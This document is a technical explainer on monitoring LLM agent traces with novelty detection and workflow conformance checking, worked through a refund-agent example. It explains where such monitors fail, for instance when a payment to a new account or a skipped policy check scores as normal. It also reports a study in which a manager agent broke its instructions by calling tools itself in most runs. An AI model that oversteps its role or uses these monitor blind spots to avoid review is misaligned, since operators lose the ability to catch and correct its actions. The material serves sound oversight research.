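# Representing AI agent trajectories for novelty scoring: prompts, plans, tool calls and workflow conformance

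## The trace of an agent's work and what counts as a deviation that matters

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by using external functions, called tools. A user types a request, and the model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. Some tools only look up information, but others send email or move money, and a mistake with those can do harm.

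Companies that run agents in volume keep a record of each run, but their staff cannot read every record. Novelty detection can help choose which ones to read by comparing each new run with past runs that the operator accepts as normal and passing the most unusual to a person. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong, so a detector that reacts to every difference would flag too many normal runs to be useful. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on which part of the record it compares, and in what form.

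### What the log holds

A trace, or trajectory, is the ordered record of the request, messages, tool calls and tool responses in one run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses a narrower definition, a sequence of tool calls followed by a final reply, which leaves out the request and the tool responses. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) defines a trajectory as running from input to final output, including the agent's decisions, actions and intermediate results. The wider definition suits a monitor better because a tool response may have caused the agent to deviate.

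In practice, a trace starts out as scattered log entries. The nearest thing to a common format for them comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one piece of work with a name, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, all the spans of one operation share a trace ID, and every span except the first carries the ID of its parent. A program can use these IDs and the timestamps to combine entries from different machines into one ordered record.

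OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* include a short agent run in this format. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The first span covers a call to the model, which outputs a call to the tool `get_weather` with the argument "Paris". The second covers the tool's execution. The third covers another call to the model, whose input contains the question, the tool call and the tool's response ("rainy, 57°F"), and whose output is a sentence for the user. The question appears in the log twice because each call to the model includes the whole history. Joining all the spans into one text will therefore count the early messages of a long run many times.

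The table lists the fields that matter for novelty scoring, with the status that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* give them.

| Part of the run | Where it sits in the log | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and earlier messages | `gen_ai.input.messages` | opt-in |
| Plan, reasoning text, final reply | parts of `gen_ai.output.messages` | opt-in |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | recommended |
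| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | opt-in |
| Tool response | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | opt-in |
| Failure | `error.type` | required if the operation failed |
| Time | start and end of the span | part of every span |

"Opt-in" means that the logging software leaves the field out unless someone switches it on. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons are that messages are often large and likely to contain personal data. A log with the default settings therefore shows that an agent ran a tool named `issue_refund` and when it did so, but not the amount or the payee. A team that wants to score arguments has to start capturing them before it can build a reference set. It can store them in the log itself or, as OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with sensitive data, in separate storage that the log entries point to.

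Plans have no separate field. The OpenTelemetry Python library defines message parts that include text, tool calls, tool responses and "reasoning", the thinking text that some models return before they answer. A stated plan would have to appear in the text or the reasoning. If a team does not capture content, the trace retains at most the length of the reasoning, because the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes the number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

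OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also include fields for the agent's name and version. An operator can use these to sort runs before comparing them, and so avoid judging a new version by an old one's behavior. Gaps in the log are harder to handle. Application code often runs tools directly, and OpenTelemetry asks developers to add logging by hand for any tool that automatic logging does not cover. If they forget one, the trace looks the same as if the agent had skipped that step.

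The format is also still changing. OpenTelemetry labels these conventions "Development", and its notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang (2026), on the blog of the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports no official release as of 21 August. A detector that relies on exact field names may need repair after an update.

### From trace to alarm

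One example is an agent that handles refunds for a shop. In a normal run it makes four tool calls: `lookup_order` (L), `check_policy` (C), `issue_refund` (R), which refunds 40 dollars to the card the customer used, and `send_email` (E), which notifies the customer. A novelty detector for this agent needs four things.

A novelty detector needs a reference set of past runs that the operator considers normal. It also needs a representation, the form into which software converts each trace before scoring, such as a vector, a sequence of tool names or a graph. A rule then compares each new run with the reference set and produces a novelty score. The detector flags any run that scores above a set threshold, and a person reviews it.

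As a deliberately simple example, suppose a detector represents each run only by its number of tool calls, and scores it by the distance to the nearest number in the reference set. Past runs had between four and six calls, and the threshold is 3. A run with fifteen calls scores 9, so the detector flags it. A run with four calls scores 0, regardless of who received the money. Changing the scoring rule or the threshold cannot fix this, because the representation omits the payee.

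The reference set has to be large enough to contain the rarer kinds of normal run. According to Fournier and colleagues, to be 95% sure of seeing at least once a path that a share *p* of runs take, one needs *n* runs such that (1 − *p*)^*n* < 0.05. For a path that one run in a hundred takes, *n* is 299. With fewer runs, there is a fair chance that a legitimate but uncommon way of handling a refund will be scored as new the first time it occurs. Operators can set the threshold using normal runs that they kept out of the reference set. If 99 in 100 of those score below some value, a detector with its threshold there should flag about one normal run in a hundred, as long as the agent and its customers stay the same.

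A detector of this sort is a one-class detector, meaning that its designer fits it on normal runs only. A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both normal and bad runs. Labels are a large advantage where they exist, because training can pick out the differences that separate bad runs from good ones and give the rest little weight. But few operators have many confirmed bad runs, and a supervised detector may give a low score to a kind of harm missing from its examples. A one-class detector needs no bad examples, but its training data don't show which differences matter. Its designer has to supply that information, mostly through the choice of representation. Published results for supervised detectors therefore may not carry over to one-class detectors. If a supervised detector does well on tool arguments, for example, the arguments contain a usable signal, but a one-class detector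 might not find it among all the harmless variation.

Researchers report a detector's quality with a few standard metrics. Suppose five normal runs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four bad runs score 4, 7, 9 and 10.

Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags. If it flags scores of 6 and above, it catches three of the four bad runs, a recall of 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal runs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 4 raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

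AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. It does not require choosing a threshold. The nine runs above form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one bad and one normal run. The bad run that scored 4 outscores three normal runs, the one that scored 7 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five. That makes 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5 on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing representations, but it can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it averages over thresholds that no operator could use in practice. It also does not account for how rare bad runs are, which largely determines how many false alarms people must review.

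### Consequential deviations and superficial variation

Someone must decide which runs are bad before any of these figures can be calculated. For this purpose, a consequential deviation is a departure from normal runs that changes what happens in the world, such as a payment to a new payee or a skipped check. Superficial variation is a difference with no effect that matters, such as different wording or a harmless change of order. Five variants of the refund run cover the main cases.

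| Run | Tool calls | Difference from the normal run | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | L, C, R, E | none: 40 dollars to the original card | |
| Variant 1 | L, C, R, E | other wording in the email | superficial |
| Variant 2 | C, L, R, E | policy check before order lookup | superficial |
| Variant 3 | L, C, R, E | 4,000 dollars to a new account | consequential |
| Variant 4 | L, R, E | no policy check | consequential |
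| Variant 5 | L, F, C, R, E | an extra call, `read_faq` (F), which opens a help page | superficial |

Some of these verdicts depend on facts about the shop. Variant 2 is harmless because `lookup_order` and `check_policy` only read information, neither needs the other's result, and both still come before the payment. The change in sequence would have mattered if the agent had checked the policy after issuing the refund. Variant 1 is harmless because the new email goes to the same customer and contains the same facts, but an email that promised a second refund would be consequential. Variant 4 is the most debatable, because if the order qualified for a refund anyway, the customer gets the same 40 dollars and nobody is worse off that day. It still counts as consequential because the agent paid without knowing whether the order qualified, and an agent that does this regularly will eventually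 refund orders that don't.

Superficial deviations are hardest to tell apart from ones that matter when they occur in tool arguments. Yagubyan ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, even when the agents used the same tools in the same order, so most differences in reply text are superficial. He also calls variation in arguments benign because it had no significant link with failure. For example, the agents wrote "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, and the lookup ignored capitals. But these were ordinary tasks on simulated tools, and nobody was trying to redirect a payment. The new account in variant 3 is also a difference in arguments, and a designer who treated all such differences as benign would discard it.

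A detector measures how novel a run is, not whether it is harmful. If a customer writes in a language the shop has never dealt with, the run is novel, but the refund may well be legitimate. A harmful run that looks familiar is a worse problem for a detector. For example, a thief who has taken over a customer's account may get an ordinary 40-dollar refund on an ordinary order, with nothing unusual in the trace.

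Harmful behavior can also look familiar because it is common in the reference set. Fournier and colleagues ran a toy calculator, built from three cooperating agents, 290 times on the same sum. In a few runs, one agent called a tool for evaluating parentheses although the sum had none, which was odd but only wasted a step. The manager agent was instructed to delegate the arithmetic and not to call any tools itself, but it called them in most runs. A detector with those 290 runs as its reference set would score the unnecessary parentheses call as novel and the manager's breach of its role as normal. No choice of representation solves that problem. Someone has to inspect the reference set, or write down what the agent is supposed to do and compare its runs with that.

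For deviations that do leave a mark in the trace, designers have several representations to choose from:

- An embedding of the request is a vector that a model computes from the user's text, so that requests with similar meanings lie close together.
- An embedding of the plan, or of the whole trace read as text, applies the same technique to what the agent wrote and did.
- A count of tool names keeps how often the agent used each tool and drops the order.
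- A sequence of tool names keeps the order too, either in full or as directly-follows pairs, meaning pairs of calls that come immediately one after the other.
- Tool calls with arguments and responses add the amounts, recipients and other values on which the tools acted.
- A data-flow graph links each value in an argument to the place where the agent got it, such as the request or an earlier response.
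- A conformance result measures how far the trace departs from an explicit model of the expected workflow.

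## Formal analysis: what each representation keeps and discards

A representation is a function φ that maps a trace *t* to a value φ(*t*), and a novelty score is a function *s* that maps this value to a number. If φ(*t*) = φ(*u*) for two traces *t* and *u*, then *s*(φ(*t*)) = *s*(φ(*u*)) for every possible *s*. The choice of φ therefore determines which differences between traces cannot affect the score. This is why changing the scoring rule could not fix the detector that only counted tool calls, and neither could adding more past runs or labelled examples of bad ones.

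A representation is invariant to a change if the change leaves φ(*t*) unchanged. A monitor designer wants φ to be invariant to superficial variation but not to consequential deviations. In the refund example, all five variants answer the same request, so an embedding of the request is invariant to both kinds of change. A detector that scores only the request therefore cannot distinguish any variant from the normal run.

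Two different traces will seldom have exactly the same whole-trace embedding, but nearly equal embeddings cause a similar problem. Suppose the score is the distance from a trace's vector to the nearest vector in the reference set. By the triangle inequality, the scores of two traces can't differ by more than the distance between their vectors. So if changing one account number in a long trace barely moves its vector, the score will hardly change.

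In *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data*, Lee, Tiňo and Styles (2026) study this loss of information in process mining, the field that reconstructs workflows from event logs. They define a representation's kernel as the set of processes it fails to distinguish, and they work it out before looking at any data. Some representations are coarser versions of others. Tool counts, for example, can be computed from the sequence of tool names, which can be computed from the sequence of complete tool calls. Two runs that differ in the coarser form always differ in the finer one too. A finer representation can still make detection worse, because it adds differences that don't matter.

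### Scoring the refund runs by pairs of calls

Commercial process-mining tools start by computing a table of directly-follows pairs. *Increasing Scalability of Process Mining using Event Dataframes* (2019) notes that most process-mining algorithms need only a case ID and an activity name for each event. An engineer who feeds agent traces into such a tool may well omit the tool-call arguments as a result.

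In this example, the reference set is a single normal refund run, L, C, R, E (look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund, send the email). We put a start symbol, ▷, before each run so that the first call also forms a pair. The normal run then has four pairs: ▷L, LC, CR and RE. A run's novelty score is the share of its pairs that are not among these four.

| Run | Pairs, with new ones in bold | Score |
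| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant 1: reworded email | ▷L, LC, CR, RE | 0 |
| Variant 2: policy check before order lookup | **▷C**, **CL**, **LR**, RE | 3/4 |
| Variant 3: 4,000 dollars to a new account | ▷L, LC, CR, RE | 0 |
| Variant 4: no policy check | ▷L, **LR**, RE | 1/3 |
| Variant 5: extra call to a help page | ▷L, **LF**, **FC**, CR, RE | 2/5 |

The harmless reordering scores more than twice as high as the skipped check, and the wrong payee scores the same as a reworded email. A threshold low enough to catch the skipped check also flags variants 2 and 5, but still misses the 4,000-dollar payment to the wrong payee. Across the six pairings of a consequential variant with a superficial one, the AUROC is 0.25, worse than chance.

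The runs rank in this order because swapping two neighbouring calls usually creates three new pairs, inserting an unfamiliar call creates two, and dropping a call creates only one. A different scoring rule on the same tool names doesn't help much. Yagubyan compares tool sequences by edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and divides it by the length of the longer sequence. This puts the reordering at distance 1/2 from the normal run, the skipped check at 1/4, the help page at 1/5 and the wrong payee at 0.

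An end symbol is worth adding, and the formal definition in *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) includes one. Without an end symbol, a run that stops after the refund and never notifies the customer (L, C, R) contains no new pair. Adding the symbol gives the run the new pair "R, end" and a score of 1/4.

Accepting variant 2 as normal and adding it to the reference set reduces the reordering's score to 0, but variant 4, which skips the check, then also scores 0. Variant 2 makes the pair LR familiar, and variant 4 consists of ▷L, LR and RE, each of which now occurs in an accepted run. Pooling pairs from several runs allows combinations that no single run contained. *Event Stream-Based Process Discovery using Abstract Representations* (2017) gives a similar example, in which two four-step traces lead an algorithm to infer two relations that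 never occurred. Lee and colleagues measure this loss and find that, for processes in which five activities each occur once, the frequencies of complete sequences have 120 independent dimensions and the pooled pair table has 20. For the four tools of the refund run, the figures are 24 and 12.

Within a single run, the pairs determine the full order as long as no tool repeats. When tools do repeat, even that fails. Suppose the agent looks up the order three times:

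- L, C, L, R, L, E checks the policy before paying.
- L, R, L, C, L, E pays first and checks afterwards.

Both runs contain ▷L, LC, CL, LR, RL and LE exactly once each, so any score based only on directly-follows pairs is the same for both, with or without counts. A representation that keeps more than adjacent pairs can distinguish them, whether it is the full sequence of names or an automaton learned from agent traces.

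Recording that L and C can occur in either order handles variant 2 better. Lee and colleagues do this with a partial order, which lists only the required orderings. The normal run and variant 2 then have the same value, while variant 4 lacks a step. In a simulation of clinical sites with four known types of process, clustering with partial orders recovered the four groups perfectly (an adjusted Rand index of 1.000, where 0 is chance), while the best method that used flat sequences scored 0.633. But sequences alone aren't enough to determine the partial order. A hospital that runs blood tests and imaging at the same time produces the same log as one that runs them one after the other, in either order equally often. An algorithm that reports one or the other from such a log is relying on a built-in rule. Start and end times can show whether two steps overlapped, but whether their order matters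 depends on the tools. The refund agent's designer knows that the order doesn't matter because both tools only read data.

### How fine the alphabet should be

The run with the wrong payee scored 0 because `issue_refund` was one symbol regardless of its arguments. The designer can split that symbol, for example by three amount bands (up to 100 dollars, 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000) and two kinds of payee ("known" for the card that paid for the order and "new" for anything else). R then becomes six symbols, and the refund in variant 3 becomes "above 1,000, new payee", which no past run contains. The two pairs that include it are therefore new, so the run scores 2/4.

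That is still below the harmless reordering's 3/4, and the AUROC over the five variants rises only from 0.25 to 0.5. If the software rewrites every adjacent C, L as L, C, variant 2 scores 0 and the AUROC becomes 5/6. If the reference set also includes runs that open the help page between the lookup and the check, variant 5 scores 0 as well, and both consequential variants rank above the other three. This is a toy example, and the choices are easy because the bad runs are already known. Still, each improvement came from a fact about the shop (who counts as a known payee, which tools only read, which detours are normal), with no change to the scoring rule.

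Events that map to the same symbol cannot be told apart. For example, a $95 refund on a $40 order falls in the same band as the correct refund. A designer concerned about overpayment should instead band refunds by their ratio to the order's price.

The opposite mistake is to make the alphabet too fine. Suppose the designer puts the raw account number into the refund symbol. Every customer has a different card, so an ordinary 40-dollar refund to a customer who is not in the reference set produces two new pairs out of four and scores 1/2, the same as the 4,000-dollar payment to a thief's account. Almost every run is now new, so the score can't distinguish a thief's account from an ordinary customer's.

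An operator can check for this problem before deployment by counting how many symbols occur only once. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next symbol will be new is roughly the share of past observations whose symbol occurred once. If 900 of 1,000 past refunds went to accounts that appear only once, the next refund has about a 90% chance of looking new. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies related estimates to event logs and warns that a small sample may, by chance, contain no one-off symbols and so look complete when it isn't.

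Software can also do some of the grouping. *GECCO* (2021) merges low-level events into coarser steps as far as the user's constraints allow. In its running example, a six-event trace shrinks to three steps. For the refund agent, a sensible constraint would keep calls that move money in separate groups from calls that only read data. The user would have to supply this constraint, because the algorithm could not derive it from the frequencies.

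The same trade-off appears when φ returns numbers instead of symbols. *No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) analyses a model in which normal cases have *d* independent attributes, each with a standard normal distribution, and each bad case has a shift of Δ in just one attribute. Which attribute shifts is unknown, so the detector scores by overall density. The paper proves that, for a fixed false-positive rate, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. With a shift of three standard deviations and a false-positive rate of 5%, recall is about 85% for one attribute, about half for ten, 16% for a hundred and under 6% for ten thousand. The numbers in an embedding are not independent, so these figures don't transfer directly, but harmless variation in many attributes still makes an important change in one harder to detect.

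They found the same pattern in medical data. With healthy patients as the reference set, a nearest-neighbour detector for diabetes improved as they added the four most relevant of eight attributes, then got worse with each of the other four. In their image experiments, they also trained a simple supervised classifier on the same representations. It did notably better than the nearest-neighbour score, so the representations contained information that the one-class detector missed.

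### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Better estimates alone may not fix these problems. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model of normal runs would not be enough to identify unusual ones, at least when the score is a probability density.

A density is a probability per unit, so it depends on the units. Suppose a perfect model of refund amounts gives a density of 0.001 per dollar at 2 dollars and 0.0001 per dollar at 400 dollars. The 400-dollar refund is ten times rarer by this measure. If the designer instead models the natural logarithm of the amount, a common choice for money, the density at an amount *x* is multiplied by *x*. It becomes 0.002 for the 2-dollar refund and 0.04 for the 400-dollar one, so the small refund is now twenty times rarer. Both models are perfect, and converting between amounts and logarithms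 loses no information, but the models flag different refunds for review.

The general rule, for an invertible change of coordinates *f*, is

p_new(*f*(*x*)) = p_old(*x*) / |J(*x*)|,

where |J(*x*)| is the factor by which *f* stretches the space around *x*. Density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh derive three results from this. There is a change of coordinates that makes the distribution uniform, so that no point is rarer than any other. There is also one that gives every point whatever density someone cares to choose, within mild limits, and it only has to stretch a single coordinate. Finally, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Mapping the data to a familiar shape such as a bell curve is therefore no safeguard.

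Ordinary changes of coordinates can have large effects too. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, converted 20 photographs from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value, which shifted the log-density of individual images by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. For comparison, an earlier study found an average difference of 1.07 between two image collections that such models are supposed to tell apart. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, fitted two kinds of neural network to normal data only, and both detected a shifted signal reasonably well. After one change of coordinates both failed, and after another they systematically discarded the signal. The effect was smaller but not negligible with realistic particle-collision data. Linear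 changes, such as dollars to cents, are harmless because they stretch the space equally everywhere.

The argument assumes that the data are continuous and that the density is above zero everywhere in a convex space. Le Lan and Dinh also adopt the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an invertible change of representation should not alter which cases count as anomalies, because the anomaly is in the event and not in its description. Someone could reject this principle and say that "anomalous" only ever means anomalous in a given representation. They would still need to justify their choice of representation, which is the paper's main practical implication.

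Because of the first assumption, the proofs apply only to embeddings and to numeric arguments such as amounts. They don't cover sequences of tool names, which are discrete, so renaming the tools changes no probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but point out that discrete data have a similar problem, because someone has to decide which items count as identical. The six refund symbols and the raw account numbers are two such decisions, with very different results. The assumption of non-zero density also matters, because a call with zero probability in normal runs still has zero probability after any invertible change. A tool that the agent never normally uses therefore stands out in every lossless representation, although you can't establish from a finite reference set that its probability is zero.

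### Invariances with a reason behind them

Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring cases by the ratio of two densities, one for normal cases and one for a background that represents anomalies. The stretching factor appears in both densities, so it cancels. This requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like. Dauncey and colleagues add that common ways of generating the background, such as replacing random pixels with uniform noise, make the score depend on the representation again. They prove that the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters doesn't change with the representation. Using this gradient removes the arbitrary effect of units, but a large gradient is no better evidence of harm than a low density.

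Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend plain density as a score. The best possible score is the ratio of the density of bad cases to the density of normal ones. If bad cases are spread evenly over the space, the numerator is constant, and ranking by low density gives the highest AUROC that any score could achieve. So a designer who scores refunds by density per dollar implicitly assumes that bad refunds are equally likely at every dollar amount. Using the logarithm of the amount instead assumes that they are as likely between 10 and 100 dollars as between 100 and 1,000. Järve and colleagues also tested density in the internal representation of an image classifier and found it competitive with leading methods, although the AUROC was 0.87 with one image collection as normal and 0.73 with the roles reversed.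 Their proof shows that density works in a space where bad cases are spread evenly, but it gives no way to find that space without knowing something about the bad cases.

A designer usually knows something about which differences matter. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) divides each input into a part that determines whether it is an anomaly and a part that only reflects its surroundings, and argues that a representation should keep as much information as possible while being invariant to the surroundings. *Red PANDA* (2022) makes the task more manageable by observing that people can often name some attributes that won't matter even when they can't name the ones that will. The refund agent's designer can't list every possible fraud, but can say that the wording of a polite email is irrelevant. In *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, Hoshen (2023) describes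 an industrial inspection task in which each image should contain two screws, two washers and two nuts, in any arrangement. He and his colleagues therefore represented each image by the distribution of its parts and ignored their order. This simple method had the best overall accuracy on its benchmark. When irrelevant attributes are excluded in this way, low probability is meaningful again, because it means that a run is rare in respects that someone has reason to care about.

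When it isn't clear which invariances are right, an operator can use several representations and review a run if any of them gives an extreme score. The thresholds then have to be stricter, because five independent detectors that each flag 1% of normal runs would together flag about 4.9% of them. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) corrects for this in image detectors, and found that each of its pretrained representations suited a particular type of shift.

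### Rarity and consequence

Even with well-chosen invariances, a novelty score measures rarity. Hoshen notes that, unlike "interestingness", rarity has a precise mathematical definition: low probability. The difference matters when someone has to decide which runs to review.

Write *z* for a run's value φ(*t*), *n*(*z*) for the probability of that value among normal runs, *b*(*z*) for its probability among bad runs, and π for the share of all runs that are bad. By Bayes' theorem,

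P(bad | *z*) = π*b*(*z*) / (π*b*(*z*) + (1 − π)*n*(*z*)).

Reviewing the run is worthwhile if this probability times the loss a review would prevent exceeds the cost of the review. A one-class detector estimates only *n*(*z*).

Suppose the refund agent opens the help page in one run out of 1,000 and sends a large refund to a new payee in one run out of 200, perhaps because customers have closed their old cards. Opening the help page is five times rarer, so a rarity score ranks it first. If one in 50 of the large refunds is a theft of $4,000, the expected loss is $80 per refund, while opening the help page costs nothing. If each review costs $5, the operator should review every large refund to a new payee and none of the help-page runs. The theft rate and the loss come from fraud records and the shop's accounts, and can't be learned by modelling normal traces.

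Operators will also differ in how seriously they treat the same event. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (2022) considers two companies that both look for anomalies in cars, and concludes that an algorithm cannot identify the relevant attributes without further guidance. Operators can give this guidance as weights on symbols, or as severity penalties for departures from an expected workflow. A weight of zero affects the score in the same way as an invariance, but an operator can change the weight after an incident and rescore old runs. If the representation dropped the payee, rescoring runs to account for it requires the original trace.

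## Formal analysis: checking a trace against an expected workflow

A shop that knows how a refund should proceed can write the procedure down and compare each agent run with it. This needs no reference set of past runs, so a common mistake still counts as a mistake. In process mining, the technique is called conformance checking. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes its inputs as an event log, which holds the traces, and a process model, which specifies the intended process. The output is a list of the places where each trace departs from the model, plus a fitness value for the whole trace, where 1 means a perfect fit.

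In the refund example, the process model is the workflow L, C, R, E, with each call made once and in that order.

### Rules and token replay

The *Process Mining Handbook* (van der Aalst and Carmona, 2022) sorts the methods into three families: rule checking, token replay and alignments.

Rule checking turns the model into a list of simple conditions. The refund workflow gives four count conditions (the agent calls each tool exactly once) and six precedence conditions, one for each pair of tools (no C without an earlier L, no R without an earlier C, and so on). A run's fitness is the share of conditions it satisfies. Variant 4, which skips the policy check, breaks three of the ten, because C never happens and both R and E lack an earlier C. Its fitness is 0.7. Variant 2, which checks the policy before looking up the order, breaks only the condition that L precedes C, so its fitness is 0.9.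 This ranks the two variants correctly, but the scores depend on which conditions the designer listed.

Token replay works like a board game in which a counter, the token, marks how far the run has got. Each step removes the token in front of it and puts a new one behind it. If the agent takes a step that has no token in front of it, the software adds one and records it as missing. Any token still on the board at the end counts as remaining. Fitness is then

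½ (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ (1 − remaining / produced).

In variant 4, the lookup leaves a token in front of C. R has no token in front of it when the refund runs, so one is missing, and the token in front of C is never consumed, so one remains. Counting the tokens that start and end the run, the replay consumes four tokens and produces four, which gives a fitness of 0.75. Variant 2 also has one missing and one remaining token, but its replay consumes five and produces five, so its fitness is 0.8. The two scores are close, and the formula doesn't account for how much a particular step matters.

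### Alignments

Rehse and colleagues describe alignments as the current state of the art. An alignment matches a trace, step by step, to a run that the model allows, using three kinds of move. In a synchronous move, the trace and the model take the same step. A log-only move is a call in the trace that the model doesn't allow at that point. A model-only move is a step that the model requires but the trace lacks. Variant 4 needs one model-only move, on C:

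| Variant 4 | L | – | R | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow | L | C | R | E |

Variant 2 needs a log-only move and a model-only move:

| Variant 2 | C | L | – | R | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow | – | L | C | R | E |

Each move has a penalty, and the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. It combines the trace and the model into one graph in which every edge is a move, then finds the shortest path from start to end. If the model is a fixed sequence of steps, the total penalty equals an edit distance without substitutions. The method also works for models with choices, loops and parallel steps, although many parallel steps can make the graph too large to search.

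If synchronous moves cost 0 and the other two kinds cost 1, variant 4 costs 1 and variant 2 costs 2. The harmless reordering looks worse than the skipped check, as it did with directly-follows pairs. But unlike a count of pairs, an alignment lets the designer set a different cost for each step. If leaving out C costs 10, variant 4 costs 10. Variant 2 still costs 2, because the software can keep C in place and treat L as the step that moved. If the designer also changes the model to allow L and C in either order, variant 2 costs 0.

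Severity costs can still miss a serious violation. Suppose the agent issues the refund before checking the policy (L, R, C, E). The lowest-cost alignment keeps C and treats R as the step that moved, so this run also costs only 2. To catch it, the designer has to assign a high cost to a refund at the wrong point too. If a log-only move on R costs 10, the run costs 11 whichever step the software treats as moved, and variants 2 and 4 cost the same as before.

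Fitness is 1 minus the ratio of the best alignment's cost to the worst alignment's cost. In the worst alignment nothing matches, so every call in the trace is a log-only move and every step of the model's shortest run is a model-only move. At unit cost, variant 4 has a fitness of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and variant 2 has a fitness of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If leaving out C costs 10 instead, variant 4 falls to 0.38 and variant 2, under the strict order, rises to 0.88.

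Dividing the cost by its worst-case value makes runs of different lengths comparable, but a single deviation in a long run then barely lowers the fitness score. If a workflow has 40 steps and the agent skips only the policy check, fitness is 1 − 1/79, or about 0.99, when each deviation has a cost of 1. The raw cost is a better basis for an alarm because a skipped check adds the same amount to it in a long run as in a short one.

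### Workflows that constrain data

Variant 3, the 4,000-dollar refund to a new account, has a deviation score of 0 under all of these settings because the software matches calls by name only. The handbook's example of the same problem is a bank that offers a customer 500 euros when she applied for 200. Every step happens in the right order, so the error is visible only in the amounts.

Data-aware conformance checking adds conditions on values to the model. *CoCoMoT* (2021) uses data Petri nets, which are workflow models whose steps read and write variables. For the refund step, the conditions would be that the amount equals the order's price and that the payee is the card that paid for it. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then searches for the alignment with the lowest cost. *Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT (Extended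 Version)* (2022) starts from the standard cost function, in which a log-only move adds 1 and a model-only move adds 1 plus the number of variables the step should have written. Synchronous moves can also add to the cost, because the trace and the model may agree on the step but disagree on its values. If each wrong value adds 1, variant 3 has a cost of 2.

The table shows what each change does to the five variants. Every column keeps the changes of the columns before it.

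| Run | Every deviation costs 1 | Leaving out C costs 10 | L and C in either order | Each wrong value costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variant 1: reworded email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant 2: policy check first | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variant 3: 4,000 dollars to a new account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Variant 4: no policy check | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variant 5: extra call to a help page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
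| AUROC | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1 |

The margin in the last column is small. A run that opened the help page twice would get the same penalty as the 4,000-dollar refund, so a designer would want to give a wrong payee its own high penalty.

According to the handbook, programs that align the step names first and check the data afterwards can miss deviations. For example, a bank manager who opens a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity performs no step of the process and has permission to read applications, so neither check finds anything. Aligning steps, data access and permissions together shows that the process did not require the access. The same problem arises when an agent reads a customer's record that no request requires it to read.

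### Permissive models and discovered models

Each relaxation of the model removes some false alarms but also lets more runs through unnoticed. The extreme case is the "flower model", which permits any activity at any time. Every trace fits it perfectly, so every cost is 0 and the check detects no deviations.

Process miners measure this kind of looseness as precision, the share of the behavior allowed by the model that also occurs in the log. A model with loops allows infinitely many runs, so in practice the software counts next steps. At each point in the log, it counts the next steps that occur in the log and those the model allows, then divides the first total by the second. If the log contains only the normal refund run, the strict workflow has a precision of 4/4. A flower model with the same four tools allows any of the four calls at each of the four steps, so its precision is 4/16.

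Precision does not account for harm. With the same log, a model that permits L and C in either order scores 4/5 because it allows one unused choice at the start. This model accepts the harmless variant 2. A model that makes the policy check optional also scores 4/5, because it allows one unused choice after the lookup, but it accepts variant 4.

An analyst can write a model by hand or have software discover it from past runs. Discovery saves work, but the resulting model describes what agents did, which may differ from what they should have done. If 300 of 1,000 past runs skipped the policy check, a discovery algorithm will probably make the check optional, and skipping it will no longer count as a deviation. Filtering out infrequent behavior first doesn't help, because it removes rare but legitimate paths and keeps common errors. In Fournier and colleagues' calculator, the manager agent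 broke its instructions in most runs, so a model discovered from those runs would show the manager calling tools itself as expected behavior. Automatic model repair carries the same risk. The handbook describes a simple repair strategy that makes a step optional whenever it appears as a model-only move. Applied to variant 4, this strategy would remove the requirement that variant 4 violated.

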